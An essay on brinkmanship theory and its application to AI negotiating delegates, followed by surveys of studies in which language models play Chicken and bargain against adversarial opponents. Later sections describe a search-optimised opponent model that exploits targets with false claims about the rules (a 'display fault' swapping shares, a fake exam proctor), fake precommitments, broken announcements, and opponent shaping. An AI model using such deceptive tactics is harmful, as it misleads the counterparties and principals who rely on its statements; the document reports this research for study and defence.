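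Ellsberg also described a blackmailer whose madness is perfectly predictable. He calculates rationally but cares little about the losses of war, or will accept nothing less than total victory, so his critical risk is close to 100%. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. President Nixon, apparently without Ellsberg's help, came up with the same idea as a strategy for himself and named it the Madman Theory. He wanted North Vietnam to hear that he was obsessed with communism, impossible to restrain when angry, and in control of nuclear weapons.

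### Leaders who seemed mad

In 1969 Nixon tried to back this up by raising the alert level of some nuclear forces, hoping that a frightened Soviet Union would push North Vietnam to negotiate. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) says that Moscow eventually noticed the alert but couldn't tell what it was for, and may have taken it as a warning about the Soviet border war with China. It also argues that madness is hard to fake because foreign governments form their opinion of a leader early. Nixon himself, as vice president, had correctly decided that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing about Berlin.

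When the target does believe that a leader is mad, it can become less willing to concede. If a leader is unstable enough to start a war over one demand, conceding that demand may not prevent a war over the next. Suppose the target thinks that disaster, valued at −200, will still follow 25% of the time after it concedes. Conceding is then worth −50 instead of 0, and the formula for critical risk gives 150/300, so the target will now run a risk of up to 50% before conceding, compared with 33% before.

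The statistical evidence fits this explanation. McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021) was the first study to test the theory on many cases, using news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. Such a reputation made leaders worse at deterring challenges in general. It sometimes hurt them in crises too, though it may have helped under certain conditions. The harm appeared to come from a commitment problem. Some leaders may be called mad because they are already in bad disputes, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

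In an earlier article, McManus suggests when perceived madness might help a leader. The article classifies perceived madness by whether the leader still calculates consequences and whether the madness applies to all issues or only some, with one case for each combination.

| | Only on certain issues | On everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculates, but from extreme preferences** | Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Saddam Hussein |
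| **Does not weigh consequences** | Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

McManus argues that a leader is in the best bargaining position when adversaries believe he has extreme preferences about only the issue in dispute. Such a leader looks willing to fight over that issue but satisfied once he gets what he wants, so conceding seems likely to secure peace. Hitler's adversaries at first believed that he had extreme preferences only about uniting German nationals. They were wrong, but the belief made conceding attractive. McManus warns that other factors also affected all four cases in the study, so they illustrate the argument better than they prove it.

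Schwartz (2023) finds more support for the theory in *Madman or Mad Genius?*. Across five survey experiments, perceived madness brought limited advantages against foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. The domestic disadvantages might matter less to a company whose bargaining software makes wild threats in private, since few customers or shareholders would see the threats. The reassurance problem would remain, because the other side would still wonder whether the software would honour a deal.

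### Imitating the obstinate

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) shows how a tiny chance of real obstinacy can shape a negotiation. Two players must divide something worth 1. Each is either ordinary or obstinate, meaning it never changes its demand, and neither knows which the other is. An ordinary player can pretend to be obstinate by making the same demand as an obstinate one. The two then wait for each other to concede, while delay reduces the value of any deal.

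Suppose both demand 0.6, so that conceding leaves a player with 0.4, and the discount rate is 0.1 a week. By waiting, a player loses value at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a week. If the opponent concedes, the player gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2. Waiting is exactly worth the cost if the opponent concedes at a rate *c* where 0.2*c* = 0.04, so *c* = 0.2 a week. In equilibrium, both concede at this rate. If the opponent were slower, an ordinary player would give up at once, and if it were faster, an ordinary player would rather keep waiting. With equal discount rates *r* and equal demands *a*, the general formula is

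*c* = *r*(1 − *a*) / (2*a* − 1).

As ordinary players drop out, anyone still holding on is increasingly likely to be obstinate. If each side starts with a 1% chance of being obstinate, every ordinary player has conceded by about week 23. With a 10% chance, it takes about half as long. When ordinary players on both sides imitate obstinate ones, they gain nothing on average. Each gets the equivalent of 0.4, compared with 0.5 from an immediate even split, because of the delay.

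The same model can describe brinkmanship. If disaster leaves both players with nothing, a constant disaster risk of 0.1 a week has the same effect as the discount rate. The players concede at a combined rate of 0.4 a week and disasters occur at a rate of 0.1, so about one contest in five ends in disaster, even though hardly any players are truly obstinate.

A slightly stronger reputation for obstinacy helps a player a lot here. If one player has a 10% chance of being obstinate and the other has a 1% chance, the second concedes immediately 90% of the time. The first then averages a payoff of 0.58, while the second still gets only 0.4. A company that openly ran a few delegates with fixed demands could give all its delegates this advantage, as long as opponents couldn't tell which ones had fixed demands. An opponent that could rehearse against a delegate might be able to tell.

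Greedy demands backfire in this model too. If each player has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and one demands 0.8 while the other demands 0.6, the player demanding 0.8 concedes immediately 90% of the time. Its opponent would get only 0.2 by conceding, and so loses little by waiting.

McManus reports a related finding from political science, a model by Acharya and Grillo in which a rational leader can sometimes do better by pretending to be crazy. But both results depend on the target caring whether its opponent is obstinate. If the target refuses to make allowances for obstinacy, the opponent has much less to gain from faking it.

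### Known refusal as a defence

Suppose a delegate splits evenly with anyone who bargains normally, but sometimes stands firm against an opponent who has committed itself or acts recklessly. Let *y* be the chance that it yields to such an opponent. With the standard payoffs, committing earns the opponent 100*y* − 200(1 − *y*) on average, and an even split earns it 50. Committing is better only if *y* > 5/6. An opponent that knows beforehand that the delegate stands firm against commitments more than one time in six therefore has no reason to commit.

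Schelling advises anyone who expects a threat to show disbelief or obstinacy before the other side commits to it. Once the other side has committed, refusing no longer deters anything and only brings on the disaster.

Some opponents will stand firm despite the delegate's policy of sometimes refusing to yield. They may be obstinate, or they may never have heard of the policy. Against them, a delegate that refuses one time in six averages −33 points, while one that always yields gets 0. Each opponent that the policy deters is worth 50 points to the delegate, which then gets an even split instead of nothing. The policy therefore raises the delegate's average score if it deters more than two opponents for every three that it fails to deter.

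The required rate depends on how much the opponent fears disaster, as the next table shows.

| Disaster costs the opponent | Disaster costs the delegate's principal | Delegate must refuse more than | Delegate's average against an opponent who commits anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.5% | −45 |
| 200 | 200 | 16.7% | −33 |
| 50 | 200 | 33.3% | −67 |
| 0 | 200 | 50% | −100 |

If the shared disaster is five times worse, the principal's sacrifice to deter an opponent rises only from 33 to 45, because the delegate can refuse less often. Deterring an opponent with little to lose requires a much larger sacrifice. This gives opponents another reason to appear reckless, since a principal who believes them may decide that deterrence isn't worth it.

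The delegate can reduce its losses by refusing smaller demands less often. An opponent that commits to taking 60 points instead of 100 gains only 10 over an even split, so refusing about 4% of the time is enough to remove that gain. But the delegate can't reduce its losses by yielding only to truly obstinate opponents, because others would then have a reason to imitate them, as in Abreu and Gul's model.

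The policy may be harder to keep than to calculate, because once an opponent has committed, a principal who can intervene will want to call off the refusal. The defence is a precommitment too, so it needs the same proof and publicity as the attack. It also needs a safety margin, because an opponent can only roughly measure the delegate's refusal rate in rehearsal. Refusing 20% of the time leaves some room for error, but loses 40 points on average against each opponent who commits anyway.

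### Commitment races

If the first to commit wins, agents that can bind themselves will want to do so as early as possible, before they have thought through the consequences. Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem the commitment race in a 2019 essay about advanced AI. Two agents that each rush to demand most of the prize can end up in a disaster that neither would have chosen with more time. Even learning about the opponent can be a handicap, because an agent that discovers the other has already committed has a reason to yield.

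Winning the race to commit first is worthwhile only if the loser gives way, so a delegate known to refuse often enough removes the incentive to race. But the refusal policy has to be in place before the opponent commits, so it may only move the race to an earlier stage, when developers decide how their agents will behave. That would still be an improvement, because developers can spend months on a general policy, and two delegates that both split evenly and refuse to yield to commitments do no harm to each other. The main difficulty is agreeing on what an even split is. If each side honestly believes it deserves 60%, each will see what the other considers a fair offer as an attempt at exploitation.

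Agents may also be able to make commitments that depend on the other side's. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In Chicken, both players could submit a program that yields if the other program is identical and stands firm if it isn't. Both then get 50. A player who submits anything else faces an opponent that stands firm, and gets at most 0. Neither gains by changing programs, so this is called a program equilibrium. It is fragile, because if the two programs have the same rule but differ by one character, both stand firm and get −200 each. A program that always stands firm, paired with one that always yields, is also still an equilibrium, so reading each other's code doesn't settle who should get more.

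*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) starts from these program games and drops several of their assumptions. In its model, two AI agents dispute a resource. Before bargaining begins, each can bind itself to some or all of a program, learn about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Bargaining starts once each knows the single program the other has settled on. If their demands are incompatible, each does what its program prescribes for a breakdown, which may mean fighting.

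In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if there is no agreement. It would take everything from a delegate that always yields, but not from one that would refuse. An agent can also commit in stages, for example by binding itself early to never accept less than 50% and deciding the rest after more thought. This weakens the argument for a race to commit, because an agent can protect itself quickly without fixing every detail of its strategy.

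Agents in this model can also close the channels through which they would learn about each other's commitments. Suppose an agent plans to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. In the meantime, its opponent might commit to a high demand, but only if it expects this to influence the agent. The agent can show that it can't be influenced by visibly closing the channel, like Schelling's bargainer who can't receive letters. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky because the opponent may do the same.

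DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, in programs or otherwise. Equilibrium requires each agent to be right about what the other will do, and in these contests an agent may have good reason not to find out. An agent that can inspect the other's program before choosing its own could avoid disaster by looking. But the other program might be written to stand firm against anyone who looked first, which would leave the agent with 0. Committing to stand firm without looking does better than that on average, as long as the chance of disaster is below the agent's critical risk of one third. Two agents might each put that chance at a quarter, commit without looking, and crash. Each would have been wrong about the other, with a reason to avoid the information that would have corrected it.

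Even capable agents may not predict each other well enough from past behaviour, because an agent's record comes from other opponents, often with less at stake, and its current opponent has to guess how far that record applies. Copies of the same model might predict each other better by asking what they would do themselves, though different instructions or information could still lead them to different choices. Skill at bargaining and perfectly credible commitments are therefore not enough to rule out disaster, though this does not mean that disaster is likely.

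The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. Language models that negotiate today face very different conditions. Their opponents usually claim commitments that don't bind them, and a delegate that believes every such claim gives its opponent the benefits of precommitment even when the opponent hasn't committed to anything.

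## Experiments in which language models play Chicken

The theory so far assumes players who work out which move serves them best. Language models acquire their habits in training, and theory can't predict how often a particular model will yield, so researchers have measured this by having models play Chicken.

### How often models yield

The most detailed results come from *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 language models 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions, including 379 games of Chicken. The researchers had GPT-5.1 search the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI, for entries that involve several parties with partly conflicting interests. GPT-5.1 picked 604 entries, matched them to six standard games, and wrote a story for each match, told in the first person from each side. Each story has payoffs between −10 and 10, which the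 tested models normally don't see. GPT-5.1 then graded its own stories for realism and for fit with the intended game, and 379 of the 386 Chicken stories passed.

A separate program confirmed that the payoffs in all but one of these 379 have the right order for Chicken. Two members of the research team also sorted 30 stories, five from each game, using only the text, and agreed on 26. The stories therefore seem to describe the intended games. However, people checked very few of them, and the disputes that one model wrote may be tidier than real ones.

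Each model played against a copy of itself. It read one side's story and chose, then read the other side's story and chose again, without being told who its opponent was. The table gives results for six models and the average for all 15. The last column covers all games not counted in the first two, so it includes some in which a model gave no usable answer.

| Model | Both copies yield | One yields | Neither yields, or no usable answer |
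|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average of 15 models | 77% | 13% | 10% |

Cobben and colleagues' main score for Chicken has a narrower range, from 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 36% for Qwen3 8B. That score counts any outcome with the highest combined payoff. In a third of the Chicken stories, the combined payoff is the same whether one side yields or both do, so the score also counts one-sided victories there.

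A model that usually yields does well against its own copy but badly against an opponent that stands firm. GPT-5.2 stood firm in about 1.5% of its choices. With the payoffs used earlier (50 each if both yield, 100 and 0 if one does, −200 each if neither does), it would earn about 50 a game against its copy. Against an opponent that always stands firm, it would earn −3 and the opponent 95.5. Qwen3 8B would average about −55 against its copy if every game in its last column was a crash. But an opponent that knew its habits would do best to yield, and Qwen3 8B would then earn about 79.

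The same calculation works for two different models. If GPT-5.2 played Grok 4.1 Fast and their choices were unrelated from story to story, Grok would average about 68 points and GPT-5.2 about 29, although Grok's average against itself is negative. Cobben and colleagues paired the models with each other and found that, across all six games, Claude 4.5 Opus was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models and Grok was the worst for 14. In Chicken, the best partner is also the easiest to exploit, but the study's scores add the two sides' payoffs together and so don't show which model gained at the other's expense.

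Those pairings combine answers that the models had already given, so no model reacted to an opponent. The results show how much an opponent could gain from a model's default behaviour, but not whether the model would change that behaviour after noticing that the opponent would not back down.

An opponent that can rehearse might predict a model better than these averages suggest. Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on 278 of the stories, from all six games, and on average 92% of the runs gave the most common outcome for that story. A model that stands firm 20% of the time overall may therefore do so almost always in some disputes and almost never in others. An opponent can find out which by rehearsing the actual dispute, so the model is much less protected than if it stood firm at random.

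### Caution rather than kindness

Models that yield in Chicken are not necessarily cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation leaves both better off than mutual betrayal. Two copies of DeepSeek V3.2 cooperated in only 8% of the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma stories, but both yielded in 93% of the Chicken stories. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 18% and 95%. These models take advantage of the other player when doing so is safe, which it isn't in Chicken.

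The models' written reasoning also suggests caution. Cobben and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning of four of the players, and arguments about preventing a catastrophe were more common in Chicken than in any other game. In the theory's terms, many of these models behave as though their critical risk were low. A player who yields out of caution has no reason to keep yielding to an opponent known to back down, though one who yields out of generosity might.

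A second large study also finds that most models are cautious. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including Chicken and a version with a lower payoff for crashing. The prompts described the payoffs in words and labelled the options with neutral letters, and most games lasted ten rounds. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and simple fixed strategies. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once per combination.

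Twenty of the 25 models took the risky option in less than 9% of rounds in the Chicken games and yielded in the rest. Affonso uses the share of risky choices as the measure of risk-taking, and suggests that training penalises extreme outputs.

Affonso reports no separate results for the two versions of Chicken, so the study can't show whether a larger crash penalty makes models yield more often, as the theory predicts for players who randomise. The score also combines results against all opponents. Four of the fixed strategies were specifically for Chicken, and comparing how each model played against a stubborn one and a soft one would measure exploitability almost directly. Affonso has published the round-by-round data, so this comparison wouldn't require new games.

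These figures may not hold for long, because the same study found large changes in behavior between model generations. In its cooperation games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's smaller models went from cooperating 50.3% of the time (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's Flash models went from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso did not track changes in how models play Chicken, and caution may be more stable than cooperation. But a principal whose supplier updates the model should test it again. Providers also withdrew two of the benchmark's 15 models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests.

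### When the other side promises to yield

The benchmark result most relevant to brinkmanship comes from an attempt to make the games safer. Cobben and colleagues added a few sentences to the stories describing five arrangements that might help the two sides cooperate, and tested them on six models. In the message condition, the other party privately said it intended to take the action best for both sides together, which in Chicken was to yield. In the contract condition, it had signed a binding agreement to do so, with penalties for breaking it.

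Adding a message or a contract made Chicken more dangerous. Both sides stood firm in 6% of games with neither, 26% with a message and 38% with a contract. If the two copies chose independently, each would have stood firm about 24%, 51% and 62% of the time, respectively. Copies of one model tend to choose alike, so the true individual rates are probably lower, but the increase is large either way.

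Standing firm is the best reply to an opponent certain to yield, and the disaster happened because both players got that assurance about each other. The contract condition exaggerates the danger because each player was told only that the other was bound, whereas a real party to such a contract would know that it had signed too. The message condition is more realistic, since two agents could easily send each other reassuring messages and then each try to exploit the other's.

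Many of the models stopped yielding once a promise removed the danger, which is also evidence that they yield out of caution. An opponent who commits to a peaceful course to calm things down may therefore get nothing in return, which is the risk Hammond and colleagues saw in inflexible cooperative commitments.

The models also reacted more strongly to a contract than to a message, so they seem to distinguish commitments from cheap talk to some extent. But the messages had a large effect too. The models had some reason to believe them, because the wording often made the sender seem credible. One version mentioned a strong record of keeping commitments, and another described the message as official confirmation. No message was an unsupported promise, so the models' response to pure cheap talk remains unclear.

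None of the 20 variants (five arrangements in four wordings each) included an announcement that the other side would stand firm, so they did not test the kind of precommitment in which a driver throws away the steering wheel. This would be easy to test by replacing "yield" with "stand firm" in the same sentences.

The existing results allow a guess about how it would turn out. Models that stand firm when they believe the opponent will yield are responding sensibly to what they expect, so they would probably yield to an opponent who had believably committed to standing firm. Against many models, such a commitment might not matter much. GPT-5.2 already yields more than 98% of the time without any threat, so an opponent could beat it just by standing firm. A commitment would be more useful against a model like Grok 4.1 Fast, which often stands firm and would otherwise be dangerous to challenge.

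Over all six games, adding a mediator worked best, raising the share of outcomes with the highest combined payoff from 62% to 93%. Contracts raised it by only three percentage points. Each player read that a respected and independent mediator had privately recommended the jointly best action, so in Chicken both got advice to yield. This is simpler than what a mediator in Chicken can do in theory, which is to flip a coin and privately tell one side to stand firm and the other to yield.

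The mediator may therefore have succeeded mainly because models tend to follow advice from a source that the prompt describes as trustworthy. Unlike the message and the contract, the advice does not indicate what the other side will do, so it gives a player no reason to take advantage of them. But an opponent could invent a mediator or quote a real one selectively, and the benchmark did not test whether models would check for this.

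### Announcements that mean different things to different models

Unlike the benchmark, in which researchers wrote the messages, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models write their own. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games. In each round, an agent privately wrote down a plan, made a non-binding public announcement of what it would do, and then chose after seeing everyone's announcements. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, both in groups of a single model and in mixed groups.

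None of the six games is Chicken, but the mixed groups show how much can depend on whether a model believes what others say. In the Diner's Dilemma, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all are worse off if everyone does. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama treating announcements of cheap orders as commitments and ordering cheaply too, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding.

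The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, even though Llama saw every broken announcement. Letting Llama announce last, after hearing the others, made its results worse (0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents).

These losses can't be applied directly to Chicken. The closest games in the study are the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice, and a game about a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the players go. In both, the payoff gaps between models were below 0.40. Trust also leads to losses in a different way. A trusting diner loses by believing promises to cooperate, because it keeps its own side of the bargain. In Chicken, a trusting player loses by believing threats, whereas a player who believes a promise to yield will stand firm and may win.

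Announcements of a hard line were also unreliable in this study. In a dining game with five Llama agents, the agents broke their announcements 98.4% of the time, mostly by announcing the expensive order and then choosing the cheap one. An opponent who believed such an announcement would have given way to a bluff. No model was dishonest in every game, however. Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. So a delegate can't judge how far to trust another model's threats by how honest that model was in a different kind of negotiation.

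In the games where agents broke the most announcements, the agent's private plan already contained the deviation more than 90% of the time. A principal or an opponent who can read the agent's plans may therefore learn that a threat is a bluff before the agent makes it.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) includes Snowdrift, a game whose payoffs have the same order as Chicken's. Four models, instructed to be either cooperative or selfish, exchanged messages in ordinary language or in bare numbers before choosing. Across the study's four games, meaningful messages often changed the outcome, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model. Messages tended to reduce cooperation when at least one player was selfish. Letting two delegates talk is therefore not a dependable way to prevent a crash.

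### Wording, stakes and the missing disaster

Small changes in presentation can alter how a model plays. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, 14 models became more self-interested on average across Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma combined. The share of equilibrium outcomes (in Chicken, only one side yields) rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the share of outcomes with the highest combined payoff fell by 10.6 points. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models changed most. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

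The researchers also removed the stories and left only the payoffs, with the options labelled A and B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation nearly vanished. In Chicken, the average score barely moved, but some models changed a lot. Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 54% to 92% on the main score, and the small model Llama 3.2 3B fell from 71% to 24%. A principal who tested Grok with only a table of payoffs would conclude that it nearly always yields, and might be alarmed by how it handled a dispute described in words.

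Nobody loses anything when two models crash in these games. This would be a serious objection to experiments with human players, who have little reason to avoid a crash they know is harmless. It is a weaker objection for an AI delegate, which loses nothing in a real negotiation either. But the delegate could believe that its principal will suffer in a real negotiation and not in a game. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs that the models suspected a test and found them in only one of 478 samples of reasoning about Chicken. However, a model could have suspected a test without writing so, and the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning for half of the models.

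The games leave out more important things than the loss. In the benchmark, the model advises someone who has to choose once, and disaster is certain if both sides stand firm. None of these studies varied the probability of disaster, so none measured a model's critical risk. A model that yields in 97% of one-shot stories might hold out long against a 2% risk per round, since each round looks safe. The stories also leave out private instructions from a principal, and an order to win at all costs could easily outweigh the model's usual caution. Short games can show a model's default behavior and how easily a sentence or two changes it. Experiments with simulated nuclear crises and longer bargaining over prices come closer to testing what these games omit.

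### Repeated Chicken and training the opponent

If the parties meet again, each can learn from what the other did last time. In the cooperation games, Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a betrayal. LLaMA 3.3 70B instead cooperated more after a betrayal (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), and Affonso points out that an opponent could exploit this by betraying it.

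A model could be quick to retaliate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and still give way every time in Chicken. Retaliation is the best response to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but refusing to yield to a bully in Chicken causes the disaster. The first pattern therefore doesn't show that Claude would also stand up to a bully in Chicken.

A hostile opponent may also change how a model behaves later in the same conversation. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) ran five-round games with three players, including a version of Chicken, and gave the players personality questionnaires before and after. When one of the other players had instructions to win by any means, Llama 3.3 70B's agreeableness score fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 when all three players had the same ordinary instructions. Another model,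 gpt-oss-120b, showed no change in agreeableness. The questionnaires did not measure whether models yield, but the results suggest that bullying could make some delegates tougher during a contest, making a crash more likely than tests in a new conversation would indicate.

An opponent can also try to train the other side deliberately, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) studied simple learning programs that could predict each other's moves and adjusted their strategies after every round. An ordinary learner treats its opponent as fixed and shifts towards whatever would have scored higher. An opponent-aware learner accounts for how the other side will adjust, and chooses its own changes partly to steer that adjustment.

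In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners reliably ended up cooperating. In Chicken, each could try to teach the other to yield, and when both tried, both could end up standing firm, the worst outcome for each.

A simplified version of the learning rule, applied to the Chicken payoffs used earlier, shows how this can happen. Suppose both learners currently always stand firm, and each expects the other to cut its rate of standing firm from 100% to 60% in the next round. Against an opponent who stands firm 60% of the time, a learner would gain 1 point by yielding one percentage point more often. But the opponent would then have less reason to yield and would cut its rate by half a percentage point less. The learner would lose 1.5 points as a result, so it keeps standing firm. The other learner makes the same calculation, so the cuts they expect from each other never happen. Both remain in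 the disastrous outcome, although either would gain 200 points by yielding.

An ordinary learner would leave this trap immediately because it responds only to the direct gain from yielding. The trap arises when both learners overestimate how quickly the other will learn. In this example, they get stuck when each expects the other to cut its rate by more than 32 percentage points in a single step.

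Hutter also studied how principals choose learning methods for their agents. In a different game, one method shaped its opponents aggressively and another was more restrained. Two restrained learners did better than two aggressive ones, but an aggressive learner exploited a restrained one. Each principal did better with the aggressive method whatever the other chose, so competition between principals would favour the learners most likely to hurt each other. In Chicken, choosing learners made a good joint outcome no easier to reach than choosing moves directly.

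*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extended this work to language models. Its trained agents steered other learning models towards exploitable outcomes in repeated Chicken and other games. Such shaping works only on an opponent that learns, and a delegate that a company buys and uses unchanged does not learn from one negotiation to the next unless it keeps a record. But the company may learn on the delegate's behalf, by softening its instructions after every damaging breakdown. An opponent who can withstand a few breakdowns can then train the delegate to yield, even though the model itself does not change.

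## Experiments in which language models bargain with stubborn or adversarial opponents

In most of the Chicken experiments, models played copies of themselves or opponents with no plan for beating them. A principal has more to fear from an opponent who has studied the delegate. Researchers have mostly tested such opponents in bargaining over money, where the worst outcome is usually a lost deal, so applying the results to brinkmanship requires some adjustment.

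*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* tested language models in auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough for researchers to calculate the equilibrium. The models conceded more than equilibrium play requires and gave way under pressure. They also showed anchoring, with final results pulled towards early offers. Even in these simple games, they often reached inefficient outcomes.

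### An opponent trained only on profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, measured how much a determined opponent can take from a target model. The opponent was GPT-5.2, which began with ordinary instructions to maximise its own payoff. For five rounds, a search program wrote variations on the instructions, tested each against the target, and kept the four that earned the most as the basis for the next round. The researchers did not tell the program what an attack should look like. The best opponent then played 20 games against the target, which had not changed.

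In one game, two players split 100 points. If they reach a deal, 30 points are subtracted from each player's share, which leaves 40 points of profit between them. If they don't agree within ten turns, both get zero, so neither should accept less than 30. Before the search, the opponent and its targets shared the profit about evenly. The table shows the average profits after the search, and its last column shows how the targets did once the researchers added protective rules to the targets' instructions.

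| Target model | Opponent's profit before search | Opponent's profit after search | Target's profit after search | Target's profit with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

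All six targets lost points on average, although they could have avoided any loss by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B let the opponent take 95 of the 100 points.

GPT-5.2 seems to have been the only one of the six models to refuse any deals. The two sides' profits add up to 40 whenever they reach a deal, but they averaged only 26 in GPT-5.2's games. This implies that it refused in about 7 of the 20 games and accepted a split of roughly 90 to 10 in the other 13, losing about 20 points in each.

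The search also worked against every model in three other games: a sealed-bid auction, a sale, and a joint project. The project was worth 70 to each player and went ahead if their contributions reached 100. GPT-OSS-120B ended up contributing the full 100 itself, which left it 30 points worse off than if the project had failed. In the sale, the opponent's average profit against GPT-5.2 rose from 17.9 to 36.8, out of a possible 40.

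Many of the opponents' messages that Wang and colleagues print are false statements about the rules, although the researchers emphasise that the opponents relied mainly on negotiating tactics such as urgency and plausible-sounding constraints. One opponent told its target that a display fault had swapped the two sides' shares, so that an offer of 5 points was really an offer of 95. Another posed as an exam proctor and said the system would accept only bids from 0 to 3. These examples show that models may believe an opponent about how the game works, which is different from giving way to a threat they have understood correctly.

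One tactic in the joint project, a fake precommitment, was closer to brinkmanship. The opponent claimed to have a fixed budget of 20 and asked the target to pay the other 80. Halfway through, it abandoned this limit and offered 40, but it still got 30 of the 40 points of profit.

To protect the targets, the researchers collected the games with the worst losses, had each target model write a short list of lessons from them, and added the list to its instructions. All six models then made a profit in the splitting game, though less than half of what an even split would have given them. The researchers mainly tested the lessons against the same opponent as before. It is more important to test them against an opponent that has searched again for weaknesses, since a real opponent would do so. The researchers report preliminary evidence that the lessons usually hold up in that test, though a minority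 of cases needed further rounds.

### Why models concede too much

This may be partly because models make offers to get them accepted. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. The 216 human participants could earn real money from their trades. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program then played from the same starting positions.

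In the medium-difficulty version, GPT-4o's groups captured 62% of the possible gains and the human groups captured 59%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and made more proposals that would have left themselves worse off. The statistical program asked for more than it offered and had many offers rejected, yet it earned the most.

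Players in this experiment faced only players of the same kind. When GPT-4o gave away too much, another copy of GPT-4o received it, so the group's total barely fell. The results would probably have been very different if the group had included one greedy player.

Qian and colleagues suggest three causes: training on cooperative conversations, a lack of feedback about results, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. They did not test these, but *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second. Before training, the buyer in that study, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, typically opened with an offer close to the most it could pay. It was then trained with a reward based on how far below its budget it bought each product. It quickly learned to open low, and for a period many talks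 ended in deadlock. It finally learned to justify its low offers well enough to close deals.

Models can also understand the other side without using what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. They scored each side from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal deal.

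Telling the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's drop could be due to chance, but the information clearly did not help the seller as it should have. The models' written reasoning shows that they understood these priorities. By the middle of a negotiation, informed models had identified the other side's main priorities with about 70% accuracy. The sellers then tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for much in return. Final prices were within $1,000 of each other whether the seller or the buyer gave up its preferred car model or interior.

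The researchers required both sides to name a concession and a matching demand before every offer. When both sides knew each other's priorities, this raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient. So a delegate might correctly work out that its opponent is close to giving way and still concede first. An opponent running on a similar model might likewise fail to use what it knows about the delegate. The search used by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because it keeps whatever earns the most, whether or not the opponent understands why it works.

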